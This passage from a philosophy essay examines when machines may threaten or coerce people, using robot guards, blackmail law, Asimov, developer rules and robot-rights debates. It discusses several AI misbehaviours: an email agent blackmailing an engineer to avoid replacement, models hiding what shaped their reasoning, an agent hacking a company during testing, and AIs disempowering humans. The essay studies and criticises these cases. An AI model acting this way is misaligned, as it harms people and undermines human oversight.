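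Mill discussed a case very like the gate. Someone is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought that a bystander could pull him back, because the person crossing doesn't want to fall into the river. If there is time, the bystander should only warn him. A robot at a gate in front of a rotten bridge should therefore tell the walker that the bridge is rotten. If she understands this and wants to take the risk, Mill's principle forbids the robot to threaten her, even with something much milder than a gun.

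Many AI systems give advice about health, money or safety, and some may predict the results of a person's choices better than she can. On Mill's view, better predictions give a system more reasons to offer her, but they don't entitle it to make her comply. Suppose an insurer's app locks a customer's phone until he has walked 10,000 steps. Mill would object if the insurer imposed this to protect the customer's heart, even if it added years to his life, but not if the customer chose the setting because he doesn't trust his own willpower.

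Mill would probably also object to an app that left the phone alone but told the customer's friends about every missed target. He wrote of the "moral coercion of public opinion" and thought that social stigma could control people as effectively as legal penalties. He used "coercion" more broadly than most philosophers have since, and his usage would cover a good deal of ordinary disapproval.

The insurer could reply that unfit customers raise everyone's premiums, so the app protects others too. Mill's principle doesn't rule out that argument, but the insurer would need to show that the extra cost to others is large enough to justify locking somebody's phone.

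### A flower bed and a reactor

To judge whether a threat is proportionate, one can take three steps:

1. *Aim.* Is the threat meant to achieve something that the coercer may legitimately pursue?
2. *Necessity.* Would a milder method work about as well?
3. *Balance.* Is the harm excessive in relation to the harm it prevents?

The third step leaves open whether to weigh the threat itself or what happens if somebody defies it. Suppose the gate robot is guarding a flower bed. Without it, 200 walkers a year would cut across the bed, each doing £20 worth of damage, for a total of £4,000 a year. Protecting flowers is a legitimate aim, but a fence would be a milder way to do it. Even if a fence were impossible, killing somebody to save £20 worth of flowers would be grossly excessive.

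The owner might reply that the robot will hardly ever shoot. Suppose the threat is so frightening that only one walker in a million ignores it. With 200 walkers a year, the robot will kill one person every 5,000 years on average, and in that time it will save £20 million worth of flowers (5,000 × £4,000). British officials value preventing a death at about £2 million when they decide on road improvements. By that standard, the flowers saved are worth ten times as much as preventing the death, and a more frightening threat would be even easier to justify.

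This calculation leaves out the walkers' fear. The robot saves £20 per walker, so if the average walker would pay more than £20 not to have a gun pointed at her, the threat does more harm than good even if nobody is shot.

It also treats the shooting of a person as a minor drawback of running the system. The one walker in a million who ignores the threat may well be deaf, or a child, or unable to understand the language. She can object that the robot killed her over £20 worth of flowers, and the threat's success with everyone else doesn't answer that objection. If the robot will really shoot, its owner has to justify the shooting as well as the threat.

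In *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish* (1985), Warren Quinn argued that the right to punish depends on a prior right to threaten punishment. He imagined machines that detect and punish crimes without anyone deciding to punish, and argued that people could have the right to set up such machines for their own protection. Even on this view, the owner of a machine that kills people for stepping on flowers would have to show that he had the right to switch it on.

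Now suppose the robot is guarding a nuclear reactor. A saboteur who gets past the gate has a one in 50 chance of causing a disaster that kills 1,000 people, while a lost walker has a one in a million chance of causing the same disaster. A steel door would delay a saboteur until human guards arrived, reducing his chance to one in 5,000.

| Who is at the gate | Other protection | Average deaths prevented by shooting | Deaths caused |
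|---|---|---|---|
| A saboteur | None | 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 | 1 |
| A saboteur | A steel door | 1,000 ÷ 5,000 = 0.2 | 1 |
| A lost walker | None | 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.001 | 1 |

Shooting the saboteur is easy to justify if there is no other protection. With the door in place, shooting him prevents only a hundredth as many deaths, because the comparison is with the next best method rather than with doing nothing. Some would still let the robot shoot him because he is responsible for the danger and so has less right to complain, but this reason doesn't apply to the lost walker.

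The robot may not know whether an intruder is a saboteur or a lost walker. If one intruder in a hundred is a saboteur, shooting an intruder when there is no door prevents about 20 ÷ 100 = 0.2 deaths on average, so the robot shouldn't shoot them all. It may still be right to threaten them all, because a lost walker who obeys gets a fright and a longer walk home, a small harm compared with the danger from a saboteur. Kavka's idea that a threat can be right when carrying it out would be wrong therefore seems to fit the reactor case, provided that the robot doesn't shoot automatically when someone ignores the threat.

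### What police rules require

The United Nations' 1990 *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* require police to try non-violent means first, as far as possible. When force is unavoidable, officers must act in proportion to the seriousness of the offence and to their legitimate objective. They may use guns against people only for a few purposes, mainly to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury. They may intentionally kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life, which rules out killing to protect any number of flowers.

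The principles also require officers to identify themselves before firing and to give a clear warning, with enough time for the person to respond. "Stop or I'll shoot" is a conditional threat in the terms used here, but the principles require it as a protection for the person who hears it, since it gives him a last chance to avoid being shot. This makes sense when shooting him would be permissible anyway, but a warning would not make it any better to shoot a walker over some flowers.

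Some of the permissions in the principles exist because officers can die. An officer may shoot to defend her own life, and she may skip the warning if giving it would put her at undue risk. A robot has no life to protect, so a man who attacks it with a crowbar is only damaging property, and the police may not shoot people to protect property. Whether a robot could have rights to defend is a separate question. The robot could still use force if losing it would endanger someone else, as it might if the robot were the only thing stopping a saboteur from reaching the reactor.

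People also excuse some mistakes that officers make out of fear. An officer with half a second to decide whether a man is holding a phone or a gun may deserve less blame if she gets it wrong. The robot isn't afraid, and its designers had months to choose how certain it must be before it fires, so its rules should be stricter than those for an officer in the same situation. Unless other people are in danger, it can wait longer to see what the man is holding, because waiting puts only the robot at risk.

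### The aim a machine gives and the aim it has

The first step of the proportionality test concerns the coercer's aim, and a machine's stated aim may differ from the aim it acts on. Suppose the robot at the reactor says it keeps people out for public safety, but its developers trained it by giving it a point for every hour in which nobody passed the gate. On an ordinary day, a robot that aimed to protect the public and one that aimed to keep the gateway empty would make the same threats. But if the reactor caught fire, the first would let the fire brigade in and the second would threaten to shoot them.

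If a single threat is proportionate, the operative aim behind it seems to make no difference to whether it is justified. A guard who enjoys frightening people can still be right to stop a saboteur, and he saves as many lives as a kinder guard would. The aim matters more to somebody deciding whether to leave the robot at the gate, because it affects what the robot will do in situations nobody has tested.

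An operative aim can also affect how we judge a single act when the harm might be a side effect. Suppose an armed robot destroys a weapons factory and kills several civilians nearby. If its aim was to destroy the factory, we have to consider whether the deaths were excessive relative to the military gain. The attack was wrong if its aim was to kill the civilians, even if destroying the factory was worth a great deal. An investigator who can't find out why the robot fired may be unable to tell which of these standards applies.

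Asking a machine about its aims is not a reliable way to learn them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave language models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. These are old models, and the questions had nothing to do with threats, but the results show that a model can give a plausible explanation that leaves out what influenced it.

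A behavioural test, like the one for intention, gives better evidence. The reactor's owner could stage a convincing fire drill and see whether the robot let the fire brigade in.

### Machines without duties

Today's robots arguably have no moral duties, because they can't understand that a person has a right not to be shot. If so, a robot does nothing wrong by shooting somebody and, on the inheritance view, nothing wrong by threatening to. The view then has the odd consequence that someone could turn a wrongful threat into an innocent one by buying a robot to make it.

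One response is that a walker shot by a robot has had bad luck, like somebody hit by a falling rock. This is hard to accept when a person put the robot there and gave it a gun. Another response draws on Judith Thomson, who held that something can violate a person's rights without being a moral agent. On this view, the robot would violate the walker's right not to be shot even though it had no duty towards the walker. Jeff McMahan objects that neither a boulder nor a tiger is subject to moral constraints, so neither can violate a right.

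A designer could also program the robot to behave as if it had duties. This would be worth doing, because walkers care more about not being shot than about whether the robot understands why it shouldn't shoot them, but it wouldn't give the robot duties. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and B. J. Strawser argue that such machines can't act for the right reasons, and that this is a moral problem with letting machines make decisions that call for moral judgement.

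It seems better to ask what the walker has a right to, and whether anyone may set up a machine that will violate that right. The threat is then wrong because it was wrong for the owner to put the robot at the gate. White's account fits the company less well, because nobody set up the email agent to make threats. The company may only have neglected its responsibility, whereas White's mugger openly refuses his.

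When someone defends herself against a human attacker, philosophers ask whether he is *liable* to the harm, meaning that he has lost his right not to suffer it. A confused or drugged attacker may not be liable, which makes killing him harder to justify. Defense against the gate robot is simpler because the robot has no duties. A walker who can escape it by smashing its camera with a rock only has to weigh her life against the price of the camera, without asking whether the robot is liable.

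It is harder to decide how much it matters that someone can be held responsible for a wrongful shooting. Suppose human guards at the reactor would shoot three innocent people every ten years and robots would shoot one. The victims' families would have someone to blame and punish if a guard fired, but might get only compensation if a robot did. Holding a wrongdoer to account is worth something, but it would be strange to accept two extra deaths for that.

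### When the law asks what a blackmailer believed

English law defines blackmail partly by the aims and beliefs of the person making the threat. Under the Theft Act 1968, a person commits blackmail if he makes an unwarranted demand with menaces (roughly, threats), aiming to gain money or other property or to cause someone else to lose it. The demand is unwarranted unless he believes both that he has reasonable grounds for it and that the menaces are a proper means of reinforcing it.

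A good aim doesn't excuse improper means. Suppose a customer owes a shopkeeper £500. If the shopkeeper threatens to sue, he presumably believes that he is owed the money and that suing is a proper way to get it. If he threatens to tell the customer's wife about an affair, he may be just as sure about the debt, but he will find it harder to persuade a jury that he thought this was a proper way to collect it.

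The legal test is what the shopkeeper really believed, even if his belief was unreasonable. In *R v Harvey* (1981), some men had paid more than £20,000 for what they thought was cannabis. The goods were worthless, and the men threatened to maim and kill members of the seller's family unless he returned the money. The Court of Appeal limited the test by holding that nobody could believe a threat to be proper if he knew that the threatened act was a crime. This resembles the inheritance view, except that it depends on the demander's own knowledge of the law.

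The ransomware fits the Act easily, because the criminals want money and know that they have no claim to it. The email agent is harder to fit, because its aim is to prevent its replacement, which is neither money nor property, although its supplier might gain financially if it succeeded. An English court also couldn't convict the agent, because software isn't a legal person, and nobody at the company made the demand.

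If the Act were extended to machines, it would be safer to ask whether a threat was in fact necessary and proportionate than whether the agent "believed", in a functional sense, that it was proper. Investigators could look for evidence of such a belief by checking, for example, whether the agent treated the exposure of private messages as forbidden in other situations. But a test of belief would favour the worst machines, because an agent whose developer had trained it to treat every effective threat as proper would have exactly the belief that the Act accepts as a defence.

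## Coercion in machine ethics and robot rights

People who build machines have to decide in advance which threats would be proper, whereas a court judges a threat after somebody has made it. *Machine ethics*, the study of how machines should treat people, is meant to help them do this. Writers on *robot rights* ask how people should treat machines. They mostly discuss protecting machines from harm, but their views also bear on whether a machine could rightfully coerce someone for its own sake, because people may sometimes use force to defend their rights.

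### Asimov's First Law

The best-known rules for machines are the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov set out in his 1942 short story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction", to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the First or Second.

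The First Law's ban on injuring people rules out most of what a robber does, but its inaction clause can require a robot to coerce. Suppose a woman wants to climb a dangerous mountain and orders her robot not to interfere. The climb could kill her, so the robot must stop her if it can, despite her order, because the First Law overrides the Second. The robot may not injure her, but it can lock the door or hold her by the arm. It can also threaten to burn her ropes, since burning them would injure nobody. Mill would have allowed the robot only to warn her.

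A designer could avoid this result by counting the loss of freedom as a harm. The robot would then have to compare a spoiled holiday with a small chance of death, and the First Law contains no rule for weighing the two.

Asimov recognized the problem in "Little Lost Robot" (1947), in which scientists work near radiation that is safe in small doses, but robots keep rushing in to rescue them. The manufacturer therefore builds some robots without the clause that forbids them to let humans come to harm through inaction. Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, points out that such a robot could drop a weight on somebody, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then choose not to. Dropping the weight wouldn't injure anyone if the robot meant to catch it, and once the robot had let go, nothing would require it to.

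"The Evitable Conflict" (1950) applies the First Law to a whole society. Four computers, called the Machines, run the world economy, and small things start to go wrong. Calvin works out that the Machines are making these mistakes on purpose, so that members of a movement against them lose their positions. She thinks the Machines have extended the First Law from individual people to humanity. Humanity would suffer without them, so they protect themselves, while doing their opponents as little harm as they can. The politician she is talking to finds this horrible, but she suggests it may be wonderful.

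On Nozick's account, the Machines coerce nobody, because they make no demands and their opponents don't know what is happening. Anderson's enforcement approach fits better, since whoever runs the economy can stop people from doing a very wide range of things. The Machines use that power to disable their opponents without threatening them, so a rule against threats would not have prevented it.

### What developers tell their models

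Today's developers publish much longer rules and use them in training. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Its seven absolute prohibitions, or "hard constraints", include helping to make biological weapons and helping anyone seize illegitimate control of a society, but not coercion in general. The document lists coercion, along with fraud and deception, as a sign that somebody is gaining power unfairly.

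Anthropic's hard constraints forbid Claude to help with a biological attack but don't direct it to prevent one. Anthropic accepts the unattractive consequence that Claude shouldn't undermine appropriate human oversight even to stop somebody else's attack. The benefit is that Claude can always obey every hard constraint by refusing to act. Asimov's robots couldn't always obey their laws this way, because the First Law also forbids them to let humans come to harm through inaction. Anthropic sides with Mill on risks that people take with their own lives. Claude may express concern about a legal but very dangerous activity, but it should respect the person's decision.

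If the agent that threatened to expose the engineer's affair were a Claude model, it would have gone against Anthropic's constitution for Claude in at least two ways. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people who are properly acting as a check on AI systems, and ranks this above its other ethical principles. It also holds Claude to a higher standard for harmful acts that nobody asked for, and nobody asked the agent to make this threat.

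Anthropic's rules on honesty and manipulation do not clearly rule out the agent's threat. They define manipulation as influencing people by illegitimate means that "bypass their rational agency", but blackmail usually relies on the victim's ability to reason. They also allow Claude to appeal to people's self-interest in ways that are "accurate and relevant". If the agent would have sent the messages, its threat was both accurate and relevant to the engineer. The objection to the threat therefore has to come from the harm it does and the oversight it undermines.

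A complete ban on threats would go too far, because it would stop Claude from helping the shopkeeper write a letter threatening to sue his customer over the debt. For most requests, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh costs against benefits, which would presumably allow that letter but rule out one threatening to reveal the customer's affair.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The current version dates from 29 October 2026 and, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is based on five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Another is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to choose and act for themselves. A model that threatened its user would weaken that ability.

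Many of the rules for agents depend on what the user has authorised. In one example, reported in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a model booking a business trip may not exceed the agreed budget of $4,000, even if doing so would serve the user's interests. In another, a user tells the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family, and has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay the fee.

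That example concerns lying, but we can also ask whether the user could have authorised the model to threaten the airline's clerk with a campaign of abuse. The user can accept risks to his own money, but the clerk hasn't agreed to anything. The Model Spec ranks some of its rules higher so that users can't waive them. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that this top level now puts more emphasis on not breaking the law or exposing private information, which would cover most blackmail. He also notes that OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects down to the level that users can override, though this may make little practical difference.

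Both companies seem to treat coercion mainly as a kind of harm or a way of exceeding authority, and neither approach condemns every threat. This resembles Wertheimer and Lamond's view that coercion is only *pro tanto* wrong. Both also admit that their models don't fully live up to these documents. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI's update followed growing scrutiny after one of its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing.

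Anthropic also has rules for its customers. Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal* reports that a usage policy applying from 12 November 2026 forbids them to use Claude to arm drones or autonomous vehicles. If Claude controls equipment that could injure somebody, a qualified person must be able to watch and stop it. An unsupervised armed robot, like the one at the gate, would break both rules whatever it said to the walker.

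### Whether better decisions give a machine authority

These rules assume that people should be in charge. A machine that made much better decisions than people might seem entitled to enforce its decisions. In "Why not Rule by Algorithms?", published in the Hungarian Philosophical Review, Zsolt Kapelner considers the strongest version of this idea. He imagines that algorithms gradually take over lawmaking and government, and make better decisions than any human could. They work without human supervision, but they don't form a single mind with desires of its own. A constitution still protects people's basic rights.

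The case for accepting such a government resembles the case for rule by experts. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues that citizens have a right to competent government. If experts are more competent than voters, that is a reason to let experts rule. The same reasoning supports rule by algorithms if they are more competent than experts.

David Estlund objects to rule by experts on the ground that coercive power needs a justification that every reasonable person could accept. People could reasonably suspect that the experts share some hidden bias, so their expertise doesn't provide that justification. John Danaher raises a related worry that citizens may be unable to examine the reasons behind algorithms' decisions.

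Kapelner doubts that objections of this kind work against algorithms. He thinks power needs such a justification because a person who orders others about risks treating them as inferiors who must serve his private will. Algorithms have no private will, so nobody would be ruling over anybody.

Kapelner's own objection is that citizens would lose their freedom. He borrows an example from Gwilym Blunt, in which a legislator sets up an apartheid system enforced by automatons that nobody can reprogram, and then dies. No living person dominates the oppressed group, but its members are plainly not free. He thinks the injustice of the laws doesn't fully explain their lack of freedom, because people under a benevolent dictator are unfree too.

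Kapelner then imagines a scientist who puts a chip in his brain. Whenever he faces a decision about his career, the chip switches off his deliberation and picks an option at random. The scientist doesn't know or care what happens to him afterwards. Kapelner thinks he is less free because his will no longer counts, even though nobody has replaced it with their own. Under the algorithms, citizens' views about how to run their society would likewise no longer count.

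This seems to conflict with Garnett's claim that nobody can be subject to a will that doesn't exist. But Garnett was explaining coercion, whereas Kapelner is describing a wider loss of freedom, which he is willing to call something other than "domination". Kapelner also questions whether the algorithms would rule by giving orders. They might instead arrange people's surroundings so that people can't help acting in certain ways, much as social media companies decide what their users see. Anderson could still call that coercion if the algorithms prevented people from doing what they wanted.

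The chip example makes Kapelner's argument look stronger than it is. The chip interferes with a man's decisions about his own life. An algorithm that sets the income tax rate leaves those decisions to him, and his single vote was unlikely to change the rate anyway. The argument is more convincing if citizens can't take their power back, but Kapelner accepts that they could, perhaps with a major effort. They lose less if this is easier to do. A town council that lets software control the traffic lights gives up very little if it can switch the software off at its next meeting.

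A machine could therefore have authority to enforce a rule because the people subject to the rule gave it that authority and can take it away. They might grant it because the machine produces good results, but good results alone don't give the machine authority. For example, a satnav has no right to lock the steering wheel, even if it is much better than the driver at finding the way.

### Kant on rights and coercion

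A machine might also claim to be defending its own rights. Kant wrote in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that a right and the authorisation to use coercion "mean one and the same thing". A creditor's right to be repaid, for example, means that the debtor may be made to pay, not that the creditor may persuade him that he ought to. On this view, a law that gave robots a right not to be destroyed would authorise somebody to coerce people who tried to destroy them.

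Giving robots rights would not have to authorise the robots themselves to coerce anyone. In Kant's state, people leave most enforcement to the courts, so a creditor may sue but may not break into the debtor's house and take the furniture. Many who have rights couldn't enforce them themselves. A baby has a right to food, and the authorities may coerce parents who withhold it. New Zealand has given legal rights to the Whanganui river. *On and beyond artifacts in moral relations* (Tollon and Naidoo, 2021) gives the river as an example of rights for things that can't feel. People represent the river in legal matters, and if a court makes a polluter pay, it coerces him on the river's behalf.

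The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished several things that people call rights, and three of them matter here:

- A *claim* puts a duty on somebody else. If a robot has a claim not to be destroyed, people have a duty not to destroy it.
- A *power* lets its holder change the legal situation. A robot with the power to sue, or a guardian with the power to sue for it, could get a court order against an attacker.
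- A *liberty* is the absence of a duty. A robot with a liberty to defend itself would have no duty to refrain from stunning the attacker.

A legislature could grant the claim without the liberty. Kant would probably have granted neither, since he thought that only persons, who can be responsible for what they do, have rights. He also accepted that some rights do not authorise coercion. If a servant agreed to a year's wages and the money lost much of its value by the end of the year, Kant thought that fairness gave the servant a claim to more, but that no judge could enforce it. A robot could likewise have a claim that people ought to respect but nobody may enforce.

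### Arguments over robot rights

Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel are the best-known defenders of the idea that machines might deserve moral consideration. Coeckelbergh starts from how a machine appears to people and how they respond to it, whereas most philosophers would first ask whether it is conscious or can suffer. As Tollon and Naidoo explain, his approach avoids having to look inside another being's mind, and it makes sense of how societies have changed their views about who matters.

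Tollon and Naidoo object that this approach would grant moral status to too many things. They love books and think people should treat books with respect, but they deny that this gives books moral status. Gunkel replies to such worries that moral standards can be social products without implying that "anything goes", but Tollon and Naidoo don't think he has explained how.

Any implication for coercion has to be inferred, because owing a machine consideration is different from permitting it to use force. People owe a horse consideration without giving it a right to threaten its rider. The relational approach also has an awkward consequence when the machine applies the pressure. Suppose the email agent adds that it is frightened of being replaced, and the engineer starts to pity it. If her pity helps give the agent moral standing, the agent has raised its own standing by influencing her feelings.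 Tollon and Naidoo want to examine the power and violence in a relationship as well as its appearance, which would at least give the engineer a reason to distrust her pity.

Joanna Bryson takes the opposite view in "Robots Should Be Slaves" (2010). She argues that robots are tools that people make and own. She doesn't defend enslaving people, because she holds that robots aren't people. She thinks it would be a mistake to build robots to which anybody owed anything. For example, a robot's memory should be backed up elsewhere, so that nobody has to consider saving the robot from a fire. It seems to follow that a robot shouldn't coerce anyone to save itself, because its designers should have given it nothing worth saving. A robot could still use force to protect somebody else, if the people in charge of it were entitled to order that.

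In "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue for AI rights without claiming that AI systems can suffer. They consider future systems whose goals conflict with those of humans. Humans might switch such a system off, and it might try to disempower them first. Salib and Goldstein compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does. They would give AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, so that both sides could gain from trade. They think a right not to be harmed needlessly, like the one many animals have, would make little difference.

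Some invented numbers illustrate how this could work for one side. The other side is in the same situation.

| | The other side keeps the peace | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 4 | 1 |
| Keep the peace without trade | 3 | 0 |
| Keep the peace with trade | 5 | 0 |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whether the other stays peaceful (4 instead of 3) or attacks (1 instead of 0). Both therefore attack and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by staying peaceful. If trade raises the value of mutual peace to 5, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. But each still does better to attack if it expects an attack, so the rights help only if both sides believe the peace will last.

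Salib and Goldstein write about conflict, but their proposal also bears indirectly on threats, because an agent that can get what it wants by contract has less reason to blackmail anyone. The proposal itself depends on coercion in the way Kant described, since an AI system can rely on a contract only if a court will make humans pay what they owe it.

One worry is that property is a source of power. An AI system that bought every source of heating in a cold village could coerce the villagers without breaking any law. Another worry is that a system strong enough to win easily might gain more by attacking than by trading, which would mean changing the 4 in the table to a number greater than 5. In that case, giving the system rights would keep the peace only while it was weak.

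### Strikes and revolts

People have often won rights by applying pressure, which suggests two models for resistance by machines. One is the strike. Workers who stop work until they get a pay rise are making a conditional threat, but many people think they are entitled to make it, because nobody has the right to force them to work.

Claude can end a conversation with a persistently abusive user, and the new usage policy also forbids sustained and pointless cruelty towards Anthropic's models. According to Clubic, the user can start another conversation at once. Ending a conversation may look like a small strike, but it is closer to walking out of a room because Claude makes no demand. It would be a strike if Claude refused to talk to anybody until Anthropic gave it more computing power.

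Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, even if Anthropic asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. Such a refusal may ruin someone's plans without coercing them, because they had no right to the help.

The comparison with strikes is weaker when a machine makes demands for its own benefit. Strikers lose their wages, so they have a reason to settle, while a machine may be able to hold out indefinitely without losing anything. A hospital can sometimes bring in other staff during a strike, but if one system controls every ventilator, its refusal to work is a threat to kill patients, which is unacceptable even if it is called a strike.

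The other model is the slave revolt. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which artificial workers rise up against humans, and Čapek took it from a Czech word for forced labour. Real revolts show that someone can be entitled to resist without having a legal right to. In 1834, Frederick Douglass, then enslaved in Maryland, fought off Edward Covey, a farmer who was trying to whip him. Douglass wrote that Covey never whipped him again. The law supported Covey, but hardly anyone today would say that Douglass did wrong.

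If a machine had interests like Douglass's, its lack of legal rights wouldn't settle whether it would be justified in resisting. The usual reply is that machines have no interests, so they have nothing to defend. When researchers switch off the CoinRun agent, which had learned to run to the right, nothing bad seems to happen to it, even though it can no longer pursue that aim. An aim in this functional sense may be enough for a machine to coerce someone, but a machine would need more than that to have a grievance.

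Nobody knows whether any machine has interests or ever will, and Anthropic calls Claude's moral status deeply uncertain. This uncertainty is a better answer than the point that companies have rights without having feelings. A company's rights protect the people who own it, work for it or deal with it, while a machine's grievance would have to be its own.

This uncertainty supports protecting machines more than it supports letting them coerce people. Suppose there is a one in 100 chance that a model can suffer. That may be reason enough to let it leave abusive conversations, since doing so has almost no downside. But if the model blackmails somebody to protect itself, it certainly harms a person for the sake of interests that probably don't exist.

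Even full human rights would do little to justify the email agent's threat. An employee who thinks her company is dismissing her unfairly may go to a tribunal or join a strike, but she may not threaten to tell her manager's husband about an affair. If the law treated the agent as an employee, its threat would still be blackmail.

The agent's best argument would be that replacing it is more like killing it than dismissing it. The law doesn't expect a person to wait for a court while somebody is trying to kill her, and few would blame her for using a secret to save her life. But the engineer reasonably believes she is replacing a piece of software, so even if she is mistaken, she is closer to the confused attacker than to a murderer. The argument is also weaker if the company keeps a copy of the agent, as Bryson recommends, because a court could then hear the agent's case after Friday and order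 the company to start it up again.
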